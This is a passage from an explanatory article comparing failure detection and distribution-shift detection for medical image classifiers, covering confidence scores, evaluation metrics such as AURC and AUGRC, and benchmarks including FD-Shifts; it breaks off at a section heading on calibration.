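# Failure detection versus distribution-shift detection as goals for medical imaging safeguards

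## Two questions a safeguard can ask about a medical image

Hospitals and researchers use medical imaging models to help interpret radiographs, CT scans, retinal photographs, microscope slides and pictures of skin lesions. Such a model is nearly always a neural network, a program that engineers train by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on many example images. A classification model returns one answer from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A segmentation model returns an outline, such as the border of a tumor. Both kinds often make more mistakes on images from a hospital whose images were not used in training.

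Developers can therefore place a safeguard around the model. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) describes a safeguard that gives each prediction a confidence score. It accepts the prediction if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise refers the case to a human reader. The outcome to avoid is a silent failure, a wrong prediction that the safeguard accepts.

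### Two labels, four kinds of case

A medical imaging safeguard can serve either of two goals. Distribution-shift detection flags images, or batches of images, that differ from the training data, whether or not the model gets them wrong. Failure detection flags a model's individual predictions that are likely to be wrong.

To grade a safeguard, a researcher needs a correct label for every test image, and the type of label depends on the goal. The outlier label is "yes" if an image came from outside the training distribution, which makes it out-of-distribution (OOD), and the failure label is "yes" if the model's prediction on the image was wrong. A researcher can often assign the outlier label from the name of the hospital or scanner before running the model, and the label stays the same if the hospital later switches to another model trained on the same images. The failure label requires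 a prediction and a correct diagnosis to compare it with, often one that several radiologists have agreed on, and it can change with every new version of the model. Outlier labels are much easier to obtain, which probably helps explain their popularity in research.

The two labels produce four kinds of case. A model trained on chest radiographs from one hospital might correctly report a large collection of fluid around the lung on an ordinary film from the usual scanner. The image is familiar and the prediction is right, so either safeguard should accept it. The same model might miss fluid inside the lungs on a film from a newly bought portable machine. That image is unfamiliar and the prediction is wrong, so either safeguard should refer it.

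The two goals call for different decisions in the remaining two cases. Suppose the new machine produces grayer pictures, but the model still correctly reports an enlarged heart. A shift detector refers that film, and a radiologist spends time confirming a correct answer. A good failure detector does not refer it. Now suppose a cancer imaged on the usual scanner looks harmless. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, found cases like this in lung CT without any shift. Malignant nodules in their data were typically small, bright and round, and the classifier failed with high confidence on malignant nodules that were larger, darker and less sharply bounded, as the benign ones usually were. Such an image has no features that are new to the training set, so a perfect shift detector would accept it.

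These mixed cases are common in real data. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) trained two networks on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. At the NIH, about 64% of the findings that the first network flagged were wrong according to the reference labels. Some of those flags were probably correct, since the NIH labels were mined automatically from written reports and are noisy, but that still leaves many errors on familiar images. In Hanoi, the same network was better at separating radiographs with a given finding from those without it, perhaps partly because the labels there are cleaner. At Stanford, it flagged under 1% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs), down from 42% at the NIH. It still ranked the Stanford edema cases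 reasonably well, so the problem was largely the cut-off, which had been tuned at the NIH. The Hanoi and Stanford radiographs could both be called "unfamiliar", despite these different results.

### What can differ about an image

Part of the reason is that images can differ from the training data in several ways. Bungert and colleagues distinguish three and built test sets for each.

- **Corruption shift.** Something degrades the picture itself. Bungert and colleagues added blur, noise, distortion and changes of brightness to existing images. In a clinic, a patient who moves during the scan produces much the same effect.
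- **Acquisition shift.** The images come from a new site, with its own scanners and protocols. For chest radiographs, Bungert and colleagues pooled three public collections and held one back as the "new" hospital.
- **Manifestation shift.** A known disease turns up in a variant that the training set lacked. One of their tests withheld actinic keratosis, a type of skin lesion that they counted as malignant, and then asked the classifier to sort such lesions into benign and malignant.
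- **New-class shift.** The true class is one that the model was never trained to name. If a model knows only "normal", "bacterial pneumonia" and "viral pneumonia", a patient with tuberculosis guarantees an error, because the right answer is missing from the list.

The first two are forms of covariate shift, a change in how images look that leaves the set of correct answers unchanged. Under covariate shift the model can still be right, and often is. Under new-class shift it cannot, so there the outlier label and the failure label coincide. (An image with no correct answer at all, such as a knee radiograph sent to a chest model, is a separate problem.)

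Researchers also disagree about where "outside the training distribution" begins. The 2025 benchmark collection *OpenMIBOOD* sorts its 14 medical datasets into covariate-shifted in-distribution, near-OOD and far-OOD, so an image can look different and still count as in-distribution. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also limits OOD detection to shifts in meaning, which excludes a change of scanner alone. A hospital that wants an alarm for new scanners would mark the same images as outliers. The outlier label is easy to assign, but it depends on which shifts someone chooses to count. Disputed diagnoses complicate the failure label too, but it records whether the model got the image wrong, which matters to the patient.

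### Where the scores come from

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object to the habit of evaluating rival methods on separate tasks. They list three ways to get a confidence score: quantifying the model's uncertainty, training a scoring function for the purpose, or checking whether the input fits the training distribution.

The simplest score of the first type is softmax confidence. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, and the softmax function converts these into positive numbers that add up to 1. Softmax confidence is the number for the predicted class. A value of 0.97 for "malignant" is a confident prediction, while 0.55 with only two classes is close to an even split. The score needs no extra computation because the classifier already produces it.

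Entropy uses all the class probabilities instead of just one. It equals −Σ p log p, summed over the classes, so it is zero when one class holds all the probability and largest when the probability is spread evenly. Low entropy means high confidence. With two classes, entropy ranks cases in the same order as softmax confidence, so the two scores have identical results on both two-class tasks that Bungert and colleagues tested.

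Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the switching on after training, runs the same image through the network several times and averages the outputs. If the answer changes from run to run, the averaged probabilities are more even, which lowers the confidence. An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, so disagreement between them also lowers the confidence. Both methods take extra computing time for every image, and an ensemble also takes extra training.

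Scores of the second type come from an auxiliary model. ConfidNet, an example that recurs in the medical literature, is a small network on top of the classifier. It learns to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class.

The Mahalanobis score belongs to the third type. Inside the network, each image becomes a long list of numbers, its features. The score measures how far an image's features, z, lie from the mean of the training features, μ, after scaling by the covariance Σ, a table of how the training features vary and vary together:

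distance = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Because the distance is scaled by how much each feature varies, a difference of 5 is unremarkable in a feature with a standard deviation of 10 across the training images and extreme in one with a standard deviation of 1. The formula does not include whether the prediction is correct, so a malignant nodule whose features are in the middle of the training data gets a short distance whether the classifier labels it malignant or benign.

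Mathematically, each of these scores can serve either goal. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) points out that researchers can also use scores introduced for OOD detection to predict failures, and softmax confidence serves as a baseline for both. But a method that does well at one task may not do well at the other. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* cites several recent studies in which techniques optimized for OOD detection did less well at finding failures.

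### A worked example with 1,000 radiographs

A hypothetical example shows how much the two goals can differ. A hospital runs a model on 1,000 chest radiographs. The usual scanner produced 900, and the model gets 72 of those wrong (8%). A new scanner produced the other 100, and the model gets 12 wrong (12%). Radiologists have time to review 100 cases.

A perfect shift detector refers exactly the 100 images from the new scanner to radiologists. It catches 12 of the 84 errors and leaves 72 among the 900 accepted cases, an error rate of 8.0%. The rate without a safeguard would have been 8.4%, so reviewing 100 images lowers it by less than half a percentage point. Suppose a failure score that is far from perfect also refers 100 images, of which 50 are errors and 50 are correct predictions. It leaves 34 errors among the 900 accepted cases, or 3.8%.

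The comparison changes if the new scanner causes many errors. If the model gets 60 of the 100 new images wrong, the shift detector still refers the same images as before but now catches 60 of the model's 132 errors.

| Errors on the new scanner | Which 100 cases go to a radiologist | Errors caught | Error rate among the 900 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 at random | about 8 of 84 | 8.4% |
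| 12 | All new-scanner images | 12 of 84 | 8.0% |
| 12 | Lowest 100 on the failure score | 50 of 84 | 3.8% |
| 60 | 100 at random | about 13 of 132 | 13.2% |
| 60 | All new-scanner images | 60 of 132 | 8.0% |
| 60 | The best possible choice | 100 of 132 | 3.6% |

The shift detector leaves an error rate of 8.0% among accepted cases in both versions, and would do so whatever the model's error rate on the new scanner, because every unfamiliar image goes to a radiologist. The remaining errors are the model's errors on familiar images, which better shift detection cannot reduce. The benefit over having no safeguard is small when the model performs well on the new scanner's images and large when it does not (the error rate falls from 13.2% to 8.0%). The outlier label alone does not show which of these situations a hospital is in.

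The example makes favorable assumptions about both safeguards. Real shift detectors are imperfect, although a hospital can often identify a new scanner from the image file without a detector. Whether real failure scores can find 50 of 84 errors in 100 referrals varies by task and has to be tested.

### Measuring each goal

The usual yardstick for a score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. OOD AUROC takes the outlier label as the truth, so the positives are the unfamiliar images. Failure AUROC takes the failure label as the truth, so the positives are the wrong predictions. (For both, the ranking runs from most to least suspicious, the reverse of confidence.)

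The perfect shift detector in the example has an OOD AUROC of 1.0 in both versions, but its failure AUROC differs between them. In the first version, 12 of the 84 errors (14.3%) and 88 of the 916 correct predictions (9.6%) come from the new scanner. For a detector with a yes-or-no output, the failure AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between those two shares, or 0.52, which is barely better than chance. In the second version, the same detector has a failure AUROC of 0.70.

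Chapagai and colleagues found a real signal that reflected distribution shift but did not detect failures. They studied saliency maps, heatmaps that highlight the parts of an image on which a prediction depended most, and measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. For five of six findings, their first network's maps were less concentrated at Stanford than at the home hospital. Yet as a detector of wrong flags at Stanford, the measure had a failure AUROC of 0.487, no better than guessing. A plain confidence score, the distance between the model's output and its decision threshold, reached 0.607, which is weak but better than chance.

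Both kinds of AUROC depend only on how a score ranks cases. Failure detection therefore differs from calibration, which requires that predictions made with 90% confidence, for example, are right 90% of the time. Bernhardt and colleagues compare two imaginary classifiers that give identical answers. The first reports its true probability of being right. The second compresses those probabilities into the range from 0.9 to 1, making it very overconfident. Their calibration errors are 0.02 and 0.45, but both have a failure AUROC of 0.82. Compressing the probabilities preserves their order, so an overconfident model only needs a different threshold.

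AUROC, however, does not reflect how often the model errs. Two other measures, used together, do. Coverage is the share of cases that the safeguard accepts without referral, and selective risk is the average error among those accepted cases. In the table above, coverage is 90% in every row and the last column is the selective risk. Referring more cases lowers coverage and, if the score is any good, selective risk too. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) gives an example using everyday photographs, where selective risk fell from about 29% at full coverage to about 6% at half coverage. Errors in medical images can be harder to filter out. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the more confident half of their first network's flags in Hanoi, the share of false flags fell from 57% to 42%.

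The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage. The area under it, the AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. For example, if a score ranks five cases from most to least confident, the model's predictions in that order might be right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The safeguard accepts the top case alone, then the top two, and so on until it accepts all five.

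| Cases accepted | Coverage | Prediction just added | Selective risk | Selective risk under a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | Wrong | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | Right | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 100% | Wrong | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Average (AURC) | | | 0.197 | 0.130 |

A perfect ranking would place both errors at the bottom, but its AURC would still be 0.130 because the errors have to be included at high coverage. Excess AURC is the actual AURC minus that of the perfect ranking, here 0.067. It is meant to isolate the part of the AURC that is due to imperfect ranking. (Software that joins the points of the curve with straight lines reports an AURC of 0.157 for these five cases, but the excess is still 0.067.) The failure AUROC is 0.83, since the right prediction ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong prediction.

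A segmentation outline is rarely entirely right or wrong, so researchers commonly grade it with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and reference outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. Researchers can then compute selective risk by averaging one minus the Dice score instead of counting errors. Failure AUROC still requires each outline to be labeled a success or a failure, so someone has to choose a Dice score below which an outline counts as a failure.

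Researchers disagree over which of these numbers should decide a comparison. Bernhardt and colleagues avoid risk-coverage curves when comparing scores because an ensemble usually makes fewer errors than a single network, so its curve will be lower even if its confidence is no better at locating the errors that remain. Bungert and colleagues prefer AURC because it rewards having fewer errors. A safeguard exists to prevent silent failures, and a classifier that avoids an error has prevented one. Both positions are sensible: the first suits someone choosing a score for a fixed model, the second someone choosing a whole system. For a fixed model, the choice of metric also matters much less. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that between two models of equal accuracy, one has the better ROC curve throughout exactly when it has the better risk-coverage curve throughout.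 If the curves cross, the summary numbers can still give different rankings.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) report in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that excess AURC still varies with the model's accuracy. They also argue that AURC penalizes confident errors disproportionately. With five cases, an error in the most confident prediction adds 0.457 to the AURC, while an error in the least confident adds 0.040. Their replacement, the area under the generalized risk coverage curve (AUGRC), divides the accepted errors by the number of all cases instead of the number accepted, which makes those contributions 0.200 and 0.040. Switching to AUGRC changed the ranking of confidence scores on five of the six datasets they tested, so a narrow win on AURC alone is weak evidence that one score is better than another.

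## The 2023 critique of separate evaluations and its benchmark

At the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, Jaeger and colleagues criticized how researchers test confidence scores and introduced a benchmark called FD-Shifts. They observed that many papers open with much the same argument, that neural networks may fail silently when new data differ from the training data, so detecting wrong predictions is essential in critical tasks such as medical diagnosis. Researchers in four fields make this argument, but each field uses a different test.

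| Field | Usual test images | What earns a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | From the training distribution | Ranking right predictions above wrong ones (failure AUROC) |
| OOD detection | Familiar images mixed with new classes | Separating outliers from familiar images (OOD AUROC) |
| Selective classification | Mostly from the training distribution | Low selective risk at a chosen coverage |
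| Uncertainty quantification | Mostly from the training distribution | Giving the true class a high probability |

As a result, nobody had compared some closely related methods. For example, no experiment before FD-Shifts had included both ConfidNet, from misclassification detection, and Deep Gamblers, a technically similar method from selective classification that trains a classifier with an added option to abstain.

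### Three pitfalls and three requirements

One pitfall is that the fields define the task inconsistently, and some of their metrics exclude whole groups of methods. Uncertainty research usually uses the log-likelihood and the Brier score, which compare the predicted class probabilities with the true class, so they cannot evaluate a Mahalanobis distance, which is not a probability. They also mix ranking with calibration. Failure AUROC works for any confidence score, but it doesn't account for how often the classifier errs, which matters because some methods change the classifier itself. Jaeger and colleagues therefore require a single measure that works for every confidence score and includes the method's effect on the classifier.

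Another pitfall is that most tests cover only a small part of what makes classifiers fail. OOD researchers test almost exclusively on new classes, and the other three fields mostly use images from the training distribution. That leaves out most covariate shift, including a change of hospital. Robustness researchers had already built many realistic test sets for such changes, but those working on detecting the remaining errors had hardly used them. The matching requirement is to test scores on varied sources of failure.

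The remaining pitfall concerns OOD detection, where the stated purpose is to find a classifier's errors but the test uses the outlier label. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that sorts pictures into apes and bears. A house number is plainly an outlier, but an ape of a breed missing from the training set is much less clearly one, and the classifier may well label it correctly. A score also does better on this test if it gives high confidence to every familiar image, including those the classifier gets wrong. Jaeger and colleagues require anyone who wants to detect a classifier's errors to use the failure label, except in anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier and no diagnosis to get wrong.

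### The task in formal terms

Jaeger and colleagues define the accept-or-refer rule using a classifier m, a confidence score g and a threshold τ. The system returns the prediction m(x) for an image x if g(x) ≥ τ and withholds it otherwise. They use the failure label to evaluate g. The definition doesn't restrict where g comes from, so a softmax probability, a learned score and a distance from the training data can all be compared.

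Since g need not be calibrated, a developer can choose τ on a set of validation images so that, for example, the system refers 20% of cases, or at most 5% of the accepted predictions are wrong. Jaeger and colleagues tried an algorithm of this kind with ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, with a target error rate of 15%. On new images from the same distribution, the error rate differed negligibly from the target. On corrupted images, the guarantee on the error rate began to fail. A threshold that a hospital tunes on its own images may likewise accept too many wrong predictions on images from another scanner.

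For tests on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues count every new-class image as a failure and remove the familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. The usual OOD test rewards a score for missing these familiar errors. AURC would penalize the score for missing them, but the result would then partly reflect ordinary errors instead of new classes.

Classifier accuracy still affects the result. The paper's convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, correctly classifies 94.3% of 9,000 familiar test images, or about 8,490. Adding 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-100 brings accuracy on the combined set to 45.9%. A weaker classifier would misclassify more familiar images, so its accuracy would be lower and its AURC higher. The result also depends on the number of new images. Adding 26,032 house numbers instead lowers accuracy to 24.6%. AURC values are therefore comparable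 only between scores tested on the same mixture.

Excluding errors on familiar classes from the evaluation can change which method ranks first. In a test with unfamiliar animal species, the Deep Gamblers abstention score ranked first of 12 under the usual out-of-distribution (OOD) rules and eighth when these errors were excluded. Excluding them suits a benchmark that examines one source of failure at a time. In a clinic, ordinary errors and unknown diseases occur among the same cases, and some researchers now score them together.

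### What FD-Shifts tested

FD-Shifts uses six main datasets, one of them medical.

| Dataset | Content | Shifts tested |
|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON-17 | Patches of lymph-node tissue, with or without tumor | A new hospital |
| iWildCam | Animals photographed by automatic cameras | New camera locations; withheld species |
| BREEDS | Everyday photographs in 13 broad categories | Unseen subtypes of each category |
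| CIFAR-100 | Tiny photographs in 100 classes | Corruptions; unseen subtypes; new classes |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny photographs in 10 classes | Corruptions; new classes |
| SVHN | House numbers photographed from the street | Withheld digits; new classes |

The corruption tests apply 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five intensities. New classes are either "near", like the withheld species, or "far", like animal photographs shown to a network that classifies house numbers.

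Jaeger and colleagues tested 12 scores on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build up an image's features from small neighborhoods of pixels, and nine on a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. The transformer was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They computed the Mahalanobis score only on the transformer, following earlier work that had reported the score's best results. Most results are averages over five training runs, but the CNN results on CAMELYON are averages over ten because they varied so much.

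No method from the literature beat softmax confidence across the whole range of failures. Softmax confidence, plain or averaged over Monte Carlo dropout runs, was the best or nearly the best on familiar images and under most covariate shifts. OOD detection methods did better only on new classes, mainly those least like the training classes.

The comparison between softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis score on the transformer is especially clear because the classifiers being scored had nearly the same accuracy in most tests. In the full results, softmax had the lower AURC in all 12 tests without new classes, and Mahalanobis had the lower AURC in eight of the 11 tests with new classes. The table shows a selection of these results.

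| Transformer, AURC × 1000 (lower is better) | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON, familiar hospitals | 0.09 | 1.23 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| SVHN, familiar house numbers | 4.02 | 5.21 |
| SVHN, with CIFAR-10 images as new classes | 52.7 | 48.8 |

On the mixture in the last row, even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 47. The Mahalanobis score is about 2 points above this minimum and softmax about 6, so the win is less narrow than it looks. The outlier and failure labels nearly coincide here, so a measure of unfamiliarity should do well.

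The Mahalanobis score does not detect failures well when the hospital changes. The transformer's accuracy on CAMELYON fell from 99.6% to 83.4% at the new hospital, where the Mahalanobis score had a failure AUROC of only 0.68, against 0.79 for softmax. Every image in that test came from the new hospital, so recognizing the change of hospital does not help to identify the one in six that the classifier misread.

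The gap at the familiar hospitals is less certain. Elsewhere in the paper, Jaeger and colleagues report a softmax AURC of 1.007 for a transformer with 98.0% accuracy, rather than 0.09 with 99.6% accuracy. The two results probably come from different training runs. With so few errors, a small change in accuracy can change the AURC by a large factor.

Softmax was also not the best score in every medical test. On the CNN, ConfidNet had a lower AURC than softmax both at the familiar hospitals (5.04 against 10.1) and at the new one (132 against 143). The Deep Gamblers abstention score had the lowest AURC of all CNN scores at the familiar hospitals (4.08) but reached 218 at the new one. On the transformer, softmax with Monte Carlo dropout scored 0.05 at the familiar hospitals, slightly better than plain softmax, but 304 at the new one, where the dropout version of the classifier was right only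 60.5% of the time. A developer who tested only on images from the familiar hospitals would have chosen the worse system.

### A rounding error that handicaps softmax

Jaeger and colleagues discovered by accident that softmax confidence is sensitive to numerical precision. To save disk space, they had stored the network's raw outputs with 16 bits per number instead of 32, which made softmax confidence much worse at ranking errors. A very confident network produces probabilities such as 0.9999999999, which the computer rounds to 1. Predictions that round to 1 are tied, even if the network was more confident in one than in another.

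On CIFAR-10, rounding still affected about 82% of the transformer's predictions in the usual 32-bit format. Its failure AUROC was 0.859, compared with 0.949 at 64 bits, even though the classifier and its answers were the same. The CNNs were less confident, and their results hardly changed. On CAMELYON, the transformer's failure AUROC was 0.964 at both 32 and 64 bits but dropped to 0.886 at 16 bits.

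Earlier studies that compared softmax with other scores on transformers may therefore have underrated softmax. The problem is easy to fix by converting the raw outputs to 64 bits before applying the softmax function, or by first dividing them all by a constant so that fewer probabilities round to 1.

### The dispute over AURC and failure AUROC

FD-Shifts ranks methods by AURC, which depends on the model's accuracy. Bernhardt and colleagues object to that dependence, but Jaeger and colleagues want it. Jaeger and colleagues object instead to failure AUROC, because a method that changes the classifier also changes which predictions are wrong, and so creates its own test set.

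Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 images, and its confidence score has a failure AUROC of 0.80. A new training method causes 50 more errors, all with lower confidence than any correct prediction, and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. The failure AUROC rises to 0.87 because the added errors are easy to detect, even though the classifier now makes 150 errors instead of 100.

The original ConfidNet paper reported a better failure AUROC for ConfidNet than for Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and FD-Shifts confirmed this. On CIFAR-100, the values were 0.889 for ConfidNet and 0.875 for dropout. But dropout also improved the classifier, which had an accuracy of 75.5%, compared with 73.3% with ConfidNet. Dropout's AURC was lower as a result (67.0 against 72.7), so on average it let through fewer silent failures.

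Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, share the concern of Bernhardt and colleagues and use excess AURC as their main measure. Jaeger and colleagues had rejected excess AURC because it is meant to leave out the classifier's accuracy and so has the same problem as failure AUROC.

Choosing between AURC and excess AURC does not affect the ranking of the scores that Shin and Kim compare on any one network. The scores leave the network unchanged, so they are all evaluated on the same errors, and the two metrics differ only by a constant.

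### The flaw in AURC and its replacement

According to Traub and colleagues, AURC gives confident errors too much weight because it averages selective risk over all thresholds. At a fixed threshold, selective risk is useful to a patient because it is the probability that an accepted prediction is wrong. But the average includes thresholds at which the system accepts only a few cases, so a single error makes the error rate very high.

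If a score ranks N cases from most to least confident, an error at position k adds (1/N) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N) to the AURC. With 1,000 cases, an error in first place adds about 11 times as much as an error in the middle. AUGRC, which Traub and colleagues proposed as a replacement, averages the probability that a case is both wrong and accepted. Under AUGRC, an error in first place adds only twice as much as an error in the middle.

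When each prediction is simply right or wrong, AUGRC follows directly from accuracy and failure AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

The first term is the part of the AUGRC due to imperfect ranking, and the second is the part that would remain under a perfect ranking. Better accuracy or a better failure AUROC always lowers the AUGRC. In the example with 1,000 images, it rises from 0.023 to 0.028 after the harmful training method, correctly indicating a worse system even though the failure AUROC has improved.

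AURC does not have this property. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the Deep Gamblers abstention score with entropy from Monte Carlo dropout. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and ranked errors better, but its AURC was worse because of a few very confident errors, among 446, on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. In the full comparison of 13 scores on this dataset, switching to AUGRC moved Deep Gamblers from eighth place to third. AURC gives confident errors more weight because it divides by small denominators, and this magnifies mistakes in the reference labels. The weights do not reflect any judgment about harm, though a hospital may have good reason to fear confident errors more than others.

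The medical results depend less on the choice of metric. On CAMELYON without shift, all 13 scores kept the same rank under AUGRC. At the new hospital, ConfidNet stayed first and only lower ranks changed. Traub and colleagues tested only CNNs, but their formula also applies to the transformer. Its average accuracy and failure AUROC at the new hospital give an AUGRC × 1000 of about 43 for softmax and 58 for Mahalanobis, so the advantage of softmax there does not come from the flaw in AURC. Across the full benchmark, no other score consistently beat softmax under AUGRC, although Monte Carlo dropout improved softmax in most settings.

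### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

Later experiments have confirmed that softmax is a strong baseline for finding errors on familiar images. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested 22 scores using the FD-Shifts protocol, including several newer than the original benchmark. They used statistical tests to find which scores were indistinguishable from the best. For errors on familiar images, these were mainly softmax confidence and other scores based on the class probabilities, for both CNNs and transformers.

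Different scores led for outliers, and which ones led depended on the network. On CNNs, scores based on the raw outputs led when the new classes resembled the old ones, and scores based on the geometry of the features became stronger as the resemblance decreased. On transformers, the leading scores often measured how much of an image's features could not be reconstructed from the main patterns in the training features. A corrected version of the Mahalanobis score beat the original in 93% of comparisons on the CNN and 61% on the transformer, but it rarely reached the leading group on these small-image datasets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier took their outliers from other image collections, such as textures and scenes, so they did not test anything like a new hospital.

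Shin and Kim agree that scores designed for OOD detection, when used alone, predict failures less well than softmax. But softmax confidence reduces many features to one number, and some of the lost information could help find errors. In one transformer with 768 features, small changes in 767 independent directions leave softmax confidence unchanged, to a first approximation.

Their method, CANARY, works in four steps:

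1. Remove the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and keep the remainder.
2. Measure the distance from a new image's remainder to its 100th-nearest neighbor among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles, using correctly classified validation images.
4. Add the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight tuned on ordinary validation images.

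The second step differs from a general test of unfamiliarity because it checks whether the image is unusual for the predicted class. Shin and Kim tested the combination on five networks trained on ImageNet, under both artificial corruptions and natural shifts such as unusual renderings of familiar objects. Measured by excess AURC, it matched or improved on softmax in 382 of 385 pairs of network and shift. The largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002.

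Combining softmax with the feature distance can add very little. Two versions of the same transformer gained 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUROC, and the version with the worse softmax confidence gained more. Softmax already contained most of what the feature distance captured. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all classes added 5.6 points when the distance was used alone, but only about 0.2 when it was combined with softmax. Softmax alone is therefore no longer the best score, at least on ImageNet, but it still supplies most of the information in the combined score.

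### How far the results apply to medicine

FD-Shifts mostly uses everyday images, and its only medical evidence comes from CAMELYON, a two-class task on small patches of tissue. CAMELYON includes images from a new hospital but no new disease, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the Mahalanobis score's success with new classes extends to medical images. The later experiments by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier and the ImageNet results from Shin and Kim add no medical images.

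The critique applies more widely than the rankings, because the labels and metrics work the same way for images of apes and images of lungs. The best-performing score can change with the dataset, as ConfidNet's result on CAMELYON shows. Even the transformer's softmax score, the better of the two compared at the new hospital, was far from adequate. Its AURC × 1000 was 62.5, while a perfect ranking of the same predictions would have reached about 15.

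Medical data also have properties that these benchmarks barely cover. A single chest radiograph can show several findings, and many diseases are rare. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that when some classes are rare, scores computed from a classifier's outputs, including softmax confidence, should deteriorate before scores computed from its features. They did not test this, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are poorly suited to testing it because each dataset has the same number of images in every class.

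## Two benchmarks of error detection in medical image classifiers

Two benchmarks that use the failure label supply much of the medical evidence that FD-Shifts lacked. In 2022, Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets without adding any shift. In 2023, Bungert and colleagues applied the FD-Shifts approach to four biomedical tasks with several kinds of shift.

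### Nine scores on familiar images

The first three datasets that Bernhardt and colleagues used come from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels. The AUROC in the last column of the table is for detecting the disease.

| Dataset | Task | Image width (pixels) | Performance of the plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | Name the organ in an abdominal CT slice (11 classes) | 28 | 90.2% accuracy |
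| PathMNIST | Classify patches of colon tissue (9 classes) | 28 | 83.8% accuracy |
| TissueMNIST | Classify kidney cells (8 classes) | 28 | 66.3% accuracy |
| BUSI | Breast ultrasound: normal, benign or malignant | 224 | 74.0% accuracy |
| RSNA | Find signs of pneumonia on chest radiographs | 224 | AUROC 0.871 |
| EyePACS | Find sight-threatening diabetic eye disease | 512 | AUROC 0.899 |

The PathMNIST training and test images come from different clinical centers, so the benchmark isn't entirely free of shift.

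Four of the nine scores were softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of three networks and ConfidNet. The other five were:

- **DOCTOR**, which squares and sums all the class probabilities instead of using only the largest.
- **TrustScore**, the distance from an image's features to the nearest training image of any other class, divided by the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class.
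- **Laplace approximation**, which treats the trained weights of the last layer as the center of a bell curve of plausible weights.
- **SWAG**, which builds a similar curve from the weights that the network passed through during training and averages predictions over several draws.
- **DUQ**, which replaces the softmax layer with distances to the center of each class.

Because several of these methods also change the classifier, Bernhardt and colleagues used the same network design for every score on a given dataset and, where possible, the same trained network. They also trained every network with dropout. Some earlier studies had compared Monte Carlo dropout with softmax confidence from a network trained without dropout, so any advantage for Monte Carlo dropout might have come from the training rather than the score.

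They used two measures. One was failure AUROC. The other was the share of errors that the safeguard accepted when they set its threshold to accept 80% of correct predictions. The safeguard referred the other 20% of correct predictions, which were false alarms.

No method consistently beat softmax confidence on either measure. Ensembles classified better on all six datasets, with accuracy on OrganAMNIST rising from 90.2% to 92.1%, but they were not consistently better at detecting the remaining errors. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the tests with two other network designs, leaving out SWAG, ConfidNet and DUQ because of the computation they required, and again found that no method consistently beat softmax.

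TrustScore did well on some datasets but much worse than softmax on TissueMNIST and RSNA. On those two, the features of different classes overlapped more, so the nearest training images were probably a less reliable guide to the correct class. Distance in feature space can help find errors only if the network has separated the classes there.

Softmax confidence had a failure AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, well above chance, but at a 20% false-alarm rate it missed a very high share of errors on most datasets. To see how both can be true, suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, its failure AUROC is 0.75, and the scores of right and wrong predictions follow two bell curves of equal width. At a 20% false-alarm rate, the safeguard refers 180 correct predictions and about 54 errors, so readers review 234 images. The other 46 errors remain among the 766 accepted cases, which lowers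 the error rate from 10% across all images to 6% among those accepted.

### Why calibration is a separate goal

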